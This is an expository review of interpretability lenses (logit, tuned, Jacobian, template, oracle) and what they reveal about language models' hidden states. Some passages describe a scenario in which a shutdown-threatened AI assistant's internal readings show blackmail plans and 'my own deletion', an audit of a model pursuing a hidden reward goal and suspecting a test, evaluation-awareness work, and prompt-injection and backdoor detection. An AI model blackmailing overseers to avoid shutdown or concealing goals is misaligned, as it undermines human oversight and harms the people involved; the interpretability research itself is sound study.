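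This fits their explanation, but the success rate comes from a lenient test. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as a success if any pair worked. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

### Correct answers that disappear

A model sometimes seems closer to the correct answer at intermediate layers than at the final one. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites an early case from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), who gave models misleading worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy measured with the logit lens peaked at intermediate layers and then declined.

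Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that something similar happens when models miscount letters. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

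Yet linear probes trained on the hidden state at the word's last token recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

Datta and colleagues then took about 100 prompts that a model had answered incorrectly and used the lens to track how much more probability the model gave its wrong answer than the correct count. Much of the increase in this gap came in the final layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, that layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its MLP added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP added about 7.5 points and the attention heads almost nothing.

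They describe this as late layers suppressing the correct answer, but the gap can also widen because the wrong answer becomes more likely without the correct one becoming less likely. The choice of prompts makes the result harder to interpret, because the model got all of them wrong. The gap therefore had to be positive by the end, and it would widen late in any model that settles on its answer late. The probes don't show that the correct answer was ever ahead, since a trained probe may do part of the counting itself.

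Datta and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies internal states from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It gave only weak support for suppression. Copying in the output of one attention head moved Qwen2.5-3B 10–15% further from the correct answer on their scale. They place this head in the final layer, which they number 32, but Curth and colleagues list the same model as having 36 layers, so it is unclear whether the head is in the final layer. Datta and colleagues make a good case that hidden states contain letter counts the model fails to report, but late suppression is still mostly an interpretation of lens readings.

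Curth and colleagues observed a clearer loss in Phi-4-Reasoning, on short stories that required the model to combine ten family relations. Accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last, where the top token was often a row of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. They think this may be partly because the model's later training used a particular prompt format, which their prompts did not follow. If so, the drop resulted from how the model was formatting its reply and provides little evidence about its reasoning.

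### Depth and difficulty

Curth and colleagues used these stories to test whether models use more of their layers on harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) had found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less to the residual stream than the first, and found no sign that models use later layers to combine intermediate results. In the easiest stories, the model has to combine two relations. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The hardest stories in the main test have ten relations. There were 100 stories for each number of relations, and the answer is always a single token. The models ranged from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

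They chose the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close each layer's state was to one from which the answer can be read directly. The tuned lens would instead estimate what the state will become after further processing. The choice was reasonable, but it leaves an ambiguity when the answer becomes readable only in a late layer. The model may have worked out the answer late, or it may have worked it out early in a form that doesn't match the output vocabulary.

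In every model, family words became very likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. These models seem to need fewer layers to reach a plausible answer when the problem is simpler.

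The researchers tested this account by changing hidden states. They altered one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position. If the original prediction returned, the restored state must have contained the information responsible. In longer stories, information about the altered word generally began to spread to later positions at an earlier layer. In simple stories about siblings, it also reached the end of the prompt earlier when the story was longer, but this did not hold in stories with more varied relations. They used at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length, because the method needs a separate run for every layer and position.

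They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, using either full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or LoRA, which trains only small additions to the attention weights. In the fully fine-tuned models, the lens showed accuracy rising at later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and handled longer stories.

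Patching showed that, for longer stories, the LoRA models began combining information across positions earlier and finished later. The lens results alone suggested that difficulty made no difference, because answers emerged at similar depths whatever the length of the story. The lens did not show the change because it was applied only to the last position, and much of the extra work happened at earlier ones.

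## Why early layers read badly, and two corrected lenses

The two-hop questions showed that a word can become readable through the logit lens many layers after the model has computed it. This is most likely because training fits the unembedding matrix only to final hidden states, while an earlier layer may store the same information along different directions.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Its second axis is the direction for "Paris" and its third is the direction for "the". Suppose the hidden state at an early layer is (0, 0, 2), and the remaining layers always move whatever lies on the third axis to the second. At the early layer, the logit lens gives "the" a probability of 0.71 and each of the other tokens about 0.10. The remaining layers then add (0, 2, −2), so the final state is (0, 2, 0) and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.61. The lens returned "the" even though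 the early state already determined the answer.

### Bias and drift

The logit lens was first tried on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well, according to Belrose and colleagues. It fails on GPT-Neo, for which nostalgebraist tried a modified lens in 2021 that kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers before it. This helped a little, but on a test passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the modified lens still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

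Belrose and colleagues measured two problems with the logit lens, the first of which is bias. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, even if it were often wrong about individual tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A score of 4 bits means that, on a geometric average, the lens gives the tokens the model typically predicts about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

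When the lens has a large bias, a token's probability may rise between layers 10 and 20 in a grid of lens outputs because the model has found evidence for that token, or only because the lens underrates it at layer 10 on every prompt.

The second problem is that the hidden states' representation drifts from layer to layer. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with enormous variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as the final one.

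### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems by transforming the hidden state before unembedding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ translates the directions used at layer $l$ into those of the final layer. The vector $b_l$ accounts for what the remaining layers add on average. In the toy model, $A_l$ would map the third axis to the second, and $b_l$ would be zero.

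Belrose and colleagues trained one such pair for each layer and left the model itself unchanged. The training minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)})\big)\Big]$$

Each lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't push it to learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned. It starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Keeping the model's unembedding matrix leaves far fewer parameters to train than learning a new one for every layer. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, $A_l$ would have about 8 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix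 would have 579 million.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much lower bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also worked on BLOOM. A lens trained for one layer usually transferred to nearby layers with little loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss tended to be larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), which supports the idea that drift was part of the problem.

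Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, which better predictions alone don't show. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They removed each direction from the hidden states of Pythia 410M at layer 18 and let the model finish its computation. Directions with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

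The researchers also tested whether influential directions affect the lens's output and the model's output in similar ways. In Pythia 160M, they replaced a hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text, then compared how the two outputs changed. The changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

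Belrose and colleagues used the lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to make it misbehave. They took prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks and added a command to print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer of Pythia 12B, then looked for unusual changes across layers. Their measure of detection was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating injected prompts from normal ones. On one task, the same detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.68 with the logit lens. The tuned lens scored at or near 1.00 on five tasks, but a baseline also scored 1.00 on those five by measuring only how unusual a middle-layer hidden state was.

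The tuned lens's training objective can hide intermediate steps, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided the lens. If a hidden state representing "spider" usually leads to the answer "eight" in questions about legs, the lens reduces its loss by returning "eight" instead of "spider".

On some prompts, though, the lens's answer at earlier layers differs from the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models misleading worked examples, as Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt had done with other models. The accuracy of the answers read through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

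### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a matrix derived from the model's own computation, with no training target. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues).

Imagine nudging the hidden state at layer $l$ and token position $t$ by a tiny vector $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later positions. At each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, the final hidden state changes by approximately

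$$\frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt because the model is nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over source positions, over the same and all later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

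$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

They then apply this single matrix to any hidden state at that layer:

$$\text{JLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\,W_U\big)$$

The averaging is meant to remove effects that are specific to one prompt. For example, a direction might raise the probability of "eight" in one prompt only because the question is about legs. Over many unrelated prompts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the words that the direction tends to make the model say in general, either immediately or later.

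If the remaining layers added nothing, a nudge would reach the end unchanged, $J_l$ would be the identity matrix, and the formula would become the logit lens. In the toy model, where later layers move the third axis to the second, the matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by the early state (0, 0, 2) gives (0, 2, 0), so the J-lens reads "Paris". The J-lens also gives each token a new direction at this layer. The direction for "Paris" is (0, 1, 1), because anything on the second or third axis ends up supporting "Paris". The direction for "the" is (0, 0, 0), because nothing at this layer can lead to "the".

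Here the J-lens and the tuned lens would agree exactly. In a real model they differ because the tuned lens can use any pattern that helps it predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. The J-lens also has no equivalent of $b_l$. If later layers add the same vector to every hidden state, a nudge doesn't change that vector, so the Jacobian leaves it out.

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. Ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses in tests by Gurnee and colleagues. The results changed little when they held attention patterns fixed or used the median instead of the mean. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

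### Three lenses on Claude

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept. The concept is a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-hop questions, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. For each prompt, they chose one token position in advance and checked how high the concept ranked at any layer. They combined the results into a score that reaches 1 if the concept always ranks first.

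The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to return that token.

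One multi-hop prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but its readings in the first 58% of the layers were meaningless fragments. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers.

| Depth in the model | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
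| First third | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Mostly a fixed offset that ignores the input |
| About 38–58% | Begins to show intermediate concepts | Mostly misses them | Anticipates the output |
| About 62–92% | Shows intermediate concepts | Begins to show them too | Anticipates the output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset $b_l$, its readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. So the tuned lens predicted better in these layers mainly because it had learned which tokens are common. Lower perplexity in early layers is therefore weak evidence that a lens has decoded anything.

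The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to an intermediate concept. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Part of this difference is expected, because the J-lens is built from effects on the output.

The swap test is more convincing. It measures how much of a hidden state lies along the directions for two words, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the state alone. If the directions are right, the model should continue as if the hidden state had represented the second word instead of the first. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the paper, gives the example of asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The swap doesn't involve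 the number 6, so a later part of the model must have looked up how many legs an ant has. In all three sizes of Claude tested, swaps along J-lens directions produced the expected new answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding by Belrose and colleagues that the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model, because the two tests measured different things. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that most affect the lens's prediction also affect the model's. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction that a lens associates with a particular word to represent that word. A lens could do well on the first test by tracking the output accurately and still fail the second.

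The order reversed when the lenses were used to predict the next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they want to see what the model is working on before it has an answer. They still find the logit lens very useful in practice, because in later layers it shows much of what the J-lens does without any fitting. Even the J-lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and these typically account for no more than a tenth of the variance in a hidden state.

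### The conflicting result on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) strongly favored the logit lens over the J-lens. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model, and equally high or higher at all 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

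Most of this conflict comes from the choice of metric. The J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in Claude, so the GPT-2 result agrees with Anthropic's on this point. The main claim for the J-lens is that it can recover intermediate concepts, and the replication didn't test this for either lens.

A lens can also easily score well on this metric by favoring common tokens. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$, the J-lens won at seven of the 11 layers, but its top tokens were now almost all commas, spaces and other filler.

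The replication also tested predictions of the tokens one to five places further on. This seems a fairer test, because the J-lens averages over later positions, but the J-lens did worse here too. Its readings were worse by 8 to 9 nats in the small model (a nat is the natural-log unit of probability, so each one is a factor of about 2.7). In the medium model, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the first of these tokens to 7 for the fifth. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier one. The J-lens may do worse because a concept the model is using often isn't a word it is about to write, and because the J-lens has no offset to raise the probability of common words. Still, the result is evidence against describing the J-lens as a way of predicting future text.

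The logit lens may also work better on GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which gives early hidden states some connection to the output directions. The J-lens would then have less of a mismatch to correct.

The J-lens also depends on which positions are included in the average. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved its average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408, though the J-lens still lost at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain in Claude from excluding the first few tokens, so the estimate of $J_l$ seems to be more sensitive to these tokens in GPT-2.

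Size could be another reason, if very small models rarely work through unspoken concepts. But the cut-off would have to be low. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, applied both lenses to a 0.8-billion-parameter model, using a French prompt that asks for the season after summer. The English words "season" and "summer" ranked first or second in the J-lens around layers 16 and 17, and no higher than 999th in the logit lens. This is one chosen example, and both words are translations of words in the prompt, so it shows a difference between the lenses but very little about multi-step reasoning. Running GPT-2 on questions with known intermediate concepts would better separate the effects of size and metric.

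### Tests on larger open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his team replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He concludes that the logit lens and the J-lens can both find intermediate variables, but that the J-lens is better. Anthropic invited Nanda to comment on the paper, but the replication was independent and used another company's model.

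*J-Space* reports a small test on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On the question about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and was the top concept from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model more thoroughly. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. On the 25 US questions the model answered correctly, the state typically appeared among the J-lens's top five words at the city's token from layer 7, and among the logit lens's from layer 22. For cities in other countries, the layers were 15 and 24. As a control, they looked for a wrong state taken from another question. On the US questions, it never reached the top five at that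 position in either lens.

The gap is so large because "Dallas" is followed by "is" in the prompt. The logit lens picks out what the model will predict at that position, and "Texas" would be a poor prediction. The J-lens also accounts for effects on later positions, where the model will need information about which state Dallas is in.

Zahedi and colleagues then tried to replace the state or country represented at the city's token, for example by removing the "Texas" component and adding a larger "California" one. With J-lens directions, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of US cases and the new country's capital in 98% of the others. With logit lens directions, the rates were 38% and 25%, and random edits of the same size never worked. This is the strongest independent evidence that the J-lens finds directions the model uses.

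"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, from layer 23. Replacing it there with another state gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" rather than the capital, "Sacramento". A grid from either lens would show "Texas" in both places, and only the edits show that the model looks up the capital from the copy at "Dallas".

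The logit lens was better for another kind of edit. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "France", and tried to make it say "Tokyo" by pushing the last token's hidden state towards that word. They did the same with three other tasks. Depending on the task, logit lens directions worked for at least 90% of items from somewhere between layers 6 and 8 onwards, and J-lens directions only from somewhere between layers 22 and 30.

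A J-lens direction is meant to be the one that raises a word's score fastest, but only for small changes and on average over later positions. These pushes, by contrast, were as long as the hidden state itself and were meant to change the very next token. A vector along the logit lens direction can pass through the residual stream almost unchanged and raise the word's logit at the end. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools with little use for interventions, which is too sweeping given these results.

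The J-lens's advantage also shrinks when the target is the final answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and looked for its eventual answer before it had written any reasoning. For questions about a single fact, the answer was already the top word at some layer in 92% of cases with the J-lens and 89% with the logit lens. For questions that combined two facts, the figures were 43% and 39%. When the answer was readable, it typically appeared only one or two layers earlier with the J-lens than with the logit lens.

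J-lens swaps mostly failed on some tasks. When the model had to translate a word or give its opposite, swapping in a different word succeeded in no more than 7% of cases with either lens. Copying the entire hidden state from a prompt with the new word worked in 80–88%, so the hidden state did contain the information. The J-lens tended to rank words with many meanings lower at their own token. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because a name has much the same effect in every context, while the effects of a word like "flat" depend on which meaning applies.

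*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes a refinement that is meant to detect backdoors but could also help with this. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with learned or chosen weights.

Reading a specific property from the J-lens also depends on knowing which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings from just before a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a particular marker. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but one of the four benchmarks stayed near chance.

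## What a vocabulary readout leaves out

The tuned lens and the J-lens correct the directions that the logit lens uses at each layer, but both still return one score per vocabulary token. If a concept has no token of its own, even a perfectly corrected lens can only show pieces of it.

### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to company email discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. At one point in the transcript, the J-lens's top entries were the fragments "black" and "ext". Someone who knows the scenario will think of blackmail and extortion, but "black" could begin many other words. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together.

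On 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens recovered single-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. Swapping one concept for another also failed more often for longer concepts, because exchanging the directions for the tokens "tch" and "beeth" doesn't turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven.

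The J-lens is hard to extend to words that span several tokens. A model generates "photosynthesis" one token at a time, and the probability of the second token depends on the first, so someone would have to sample the first tokens before computing how a hidden state affects the rest.

### The template lens

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues propose as a partial solution, derives a direction for each word from examples. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. The passages covered varied topics, never used the word, and stopped just where it would naturally come next. Averaging the hidden states at the ends of a word's passages gives $\mu_w$, and the word's template is

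$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what the states share regardless of the next word. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot. Suppose the states before "blackmail" differ from the average by 2 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances are 100 and 1. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the template is (0.02, 2), because a difference of 2 is much larger relative to the usual variation in the second coordinate.

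A result called Stein's lemma connects this formula to the J-lens. If $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any smooth function $g$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

Let $x$ be the hidden state and $g(x)$ the probability that the next word is $w$. The left side is the average effect of a small change in $x$ on that probability, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The expectation on the right equals $P(w)(\mu_w - \mu)$, so apart from $\lambda$, the right side is the template times a constant. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the next word also depends on other token positions, so the lemma motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

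The template lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and its success rate stayed roughly constant as concepts got longer. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". On single-token concepts, the template lens and the J-lens performed about equally well.

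However, each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so the full list takes several million, and Claude has to write the passages first, whereas the J-lens covers every token in the vocabulary with one matrix per layer. Like the tuned lens, the template lens also learns from correlations, and in early layers it sometimes reads out the answer prematurely. A few words kept appearing on transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out. Even at the last layer, counting only words that have a template, the model's next word was among the top ten readings only 67% of the time.

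### The oracle lens

The template lens needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, which is impractical for phrases because word pairs alone would number about 161 million. The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for Claude Haiku 4.5, generates its own phrases but requires fine-tuning two more models.

The researchers train one of these, the reconstructor, on the templates to turn any phrase into a direction, and then freeze it. The other, the oracle, takes a hidden state and outputs a set of phrases, which the reconstructor converts to directions. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for how much of the hidden state can be rebuilt from a sum of these directions with nonnegative weights.

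The oracle's phrases at the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". For a piece of faulty code, they included the actual bug, "delete keys while iterating". Most phrases read like predictions of the coming text, but at line breaks and full stops they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The model's own continuations at that point were ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

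Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this contrast reflects a real difference between the hidden states, because nothing in the oracle's training distinguishes the two kinds of position. That is plausible, but the oracle is a language model and may turn loosely related content into a fluent remark. On average, its phrases explained 31% of the variance in whitened hidden states, leaving most of it unexplained. The published examples come from nine prompts, and for two of them the researchers show whichever of five attempts explained the most variance.

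The oracle lens is expected to produce fewer false claims than a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model describes a hidden state in text and a second rebuilds the state from that description. Because those two models train together, the second can learn to rebuild the state from false descriptions. The oracle lens's reconstructor is frozen, so it can't adapt in this way, but it can pass on any faults in the templates it learned from.

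### Words without relations

A ranked list also leaves out how its words relate to one another. If "dog", "man" and "bite" are at the top, the reader can't tell who bit whom.

This was a problem in a small auditing test where an AI investigator used lens readings to assess claims about what a model had represented. In one transcript, the model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model answered 42. The investigator had to decide whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered weak and ambiguous evidence. On this transcript, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with a natural-language autoencoder. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, though, because the answer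 key came from an earlier study that used one.

The number of words in a readout is also a poor guide to the number of concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any of the middle or later layers they studied. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and only one or two at a single layer. A readout full of animal names therefore probably represents the category "animals" rather than each animal separately.

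### Content without a name

The J-lens has more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so an unrestricted sum of them could rebuild any state. To measure how much the named directions cover, Gurnee and colleagues searched for the combination of a few directions, with positive weights, that came closest to the hidden state. They kept adding directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would, which in the middle layers typically happened at about 25. They then compared the variance these directions explained with the variance explained by the same number chosen from a random set, and the excess was never more than 10%.

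A hidden state represents many things at once, so they also made vectors for single concepts. For each concept, they asked the model to talk about it, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for a median of only 6–7% of such a vector's variance. Variance here is squared length, so the part these directions account for is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

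To test each part, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different item, using either the named part of the concept vectors or the remainder, with both edits scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the named part and 5% with the remainder. Even the 5% depended on named directions, because it fell to zero when the researchers held those directions at their original values in every layer.

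A small share of the variance can have a large effect because later layers respond only to the directions that their weights read. If the hidden state is (10, 1) and later layers read only the second coordinate, that coordinate has about 1% of the squared length and all of the influence. There is some evidence for this in Claude's weights, where the MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

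The 59% and 5% compare the effects of the two parts when the edits were scaled to the same size. This scaling made the named part much larger, relative to the remainder, than it naturally is, so the two parts' contributions in an ordinary run could be closer. The task also suits the J-lens, which selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

A second test used 90 two-hop questions in which the model never says the swapped concept. Swapping the named part, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, produced the new answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the named directions were held fixed. The gap between the two parts is smaller than in the naming task, but this test is better evidence that the named part matters for reasoning as well as for speech.

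The unnamed part still carries information. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the past tense from the average difference between the hidden states of past-tense and present-tense sentences, then removed the probe's component along 25 J-lens directions. A real past-tense sentence moved the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. They also gave the model a present-tense sentence and told it to imagine that the sentence was in the past. Across tense and three other properties, such instructions typically raised the J-lens reading for the property's name by several standard deviations but moved the probe's reading by about one at most.

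The probe shows only that information about tense is present, but the model's behaviour shows that the model also uses it. When asked to continue a past-tense passage, the model used the right tense, although "past" never appeared in the J-lens. "Past" did appear there while the model read the same passage to answer a question about when the events took place.

Editing a named concept can likewise leave related behaviour unchanged. After a model read a Spanish passage, swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. Much of the content that a lens doesn't name may support routine tasks like this one, since the sparse autoencoder latents without a clear token reading mostly track syntax and formatting. A word's absence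 from the lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### What a few logits keep

Most of the information lost in a vocabulary readout is lost by looking at only a few tokens. The projection itself may lose little, because there are many more tokens than dimensions, so the complete set of logits generally determines the normalised hidden state.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this loss in three models that accept images. They showed each model a picture and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", requesting a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden state, from the final logits, or from a tuned lens trajectory, which is the score of selected tokens at every layer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

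| What the probe received | Size of the object in the question (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) | Person in a photograph (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Trajectory of all forms of "yes" and "no" | 87% | 0.74 | 91% |
| Trajectory of two tokens | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Final logits, matched in number to the two-token trajectory | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
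| Final logits of two tokens | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Baseline | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |

The trajectory of about a dozen tokens retained most of what the probes could find in the hidden state, including facts unrelated to the question. The two-token trajectory retained less, but linear probes also missed some of what it did retain. A small convolutional network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring layers, detected people from the same trajectory with 90% accuracy.

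Small variations in the scores for "yes" and "no" can indicate whether a person is in the picture. Nobody would notice this by reading a ranked list of tokens, and the probes needed training examples to find it. These results therefore don't make the lens more informative to a human reader, and they don't show that the model uses the extra information in its answer.

The final logits were about as informative as a trajectory with the same number of values, roughly 66 to 82 depending on the model. Logits from a single intermediate layer were almost always less informative than those from the final layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues see a privacy risk because many commercial services let users see the top 20 final logits. Probes given only those 20 logits could recover many attributes better than chance, and 100 queries were enough on the two tasks where the researchers varied the amount of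 training data. Their trajectories all came from the tuned lens, so the figures may not apply to the logit lens or the J-lens.

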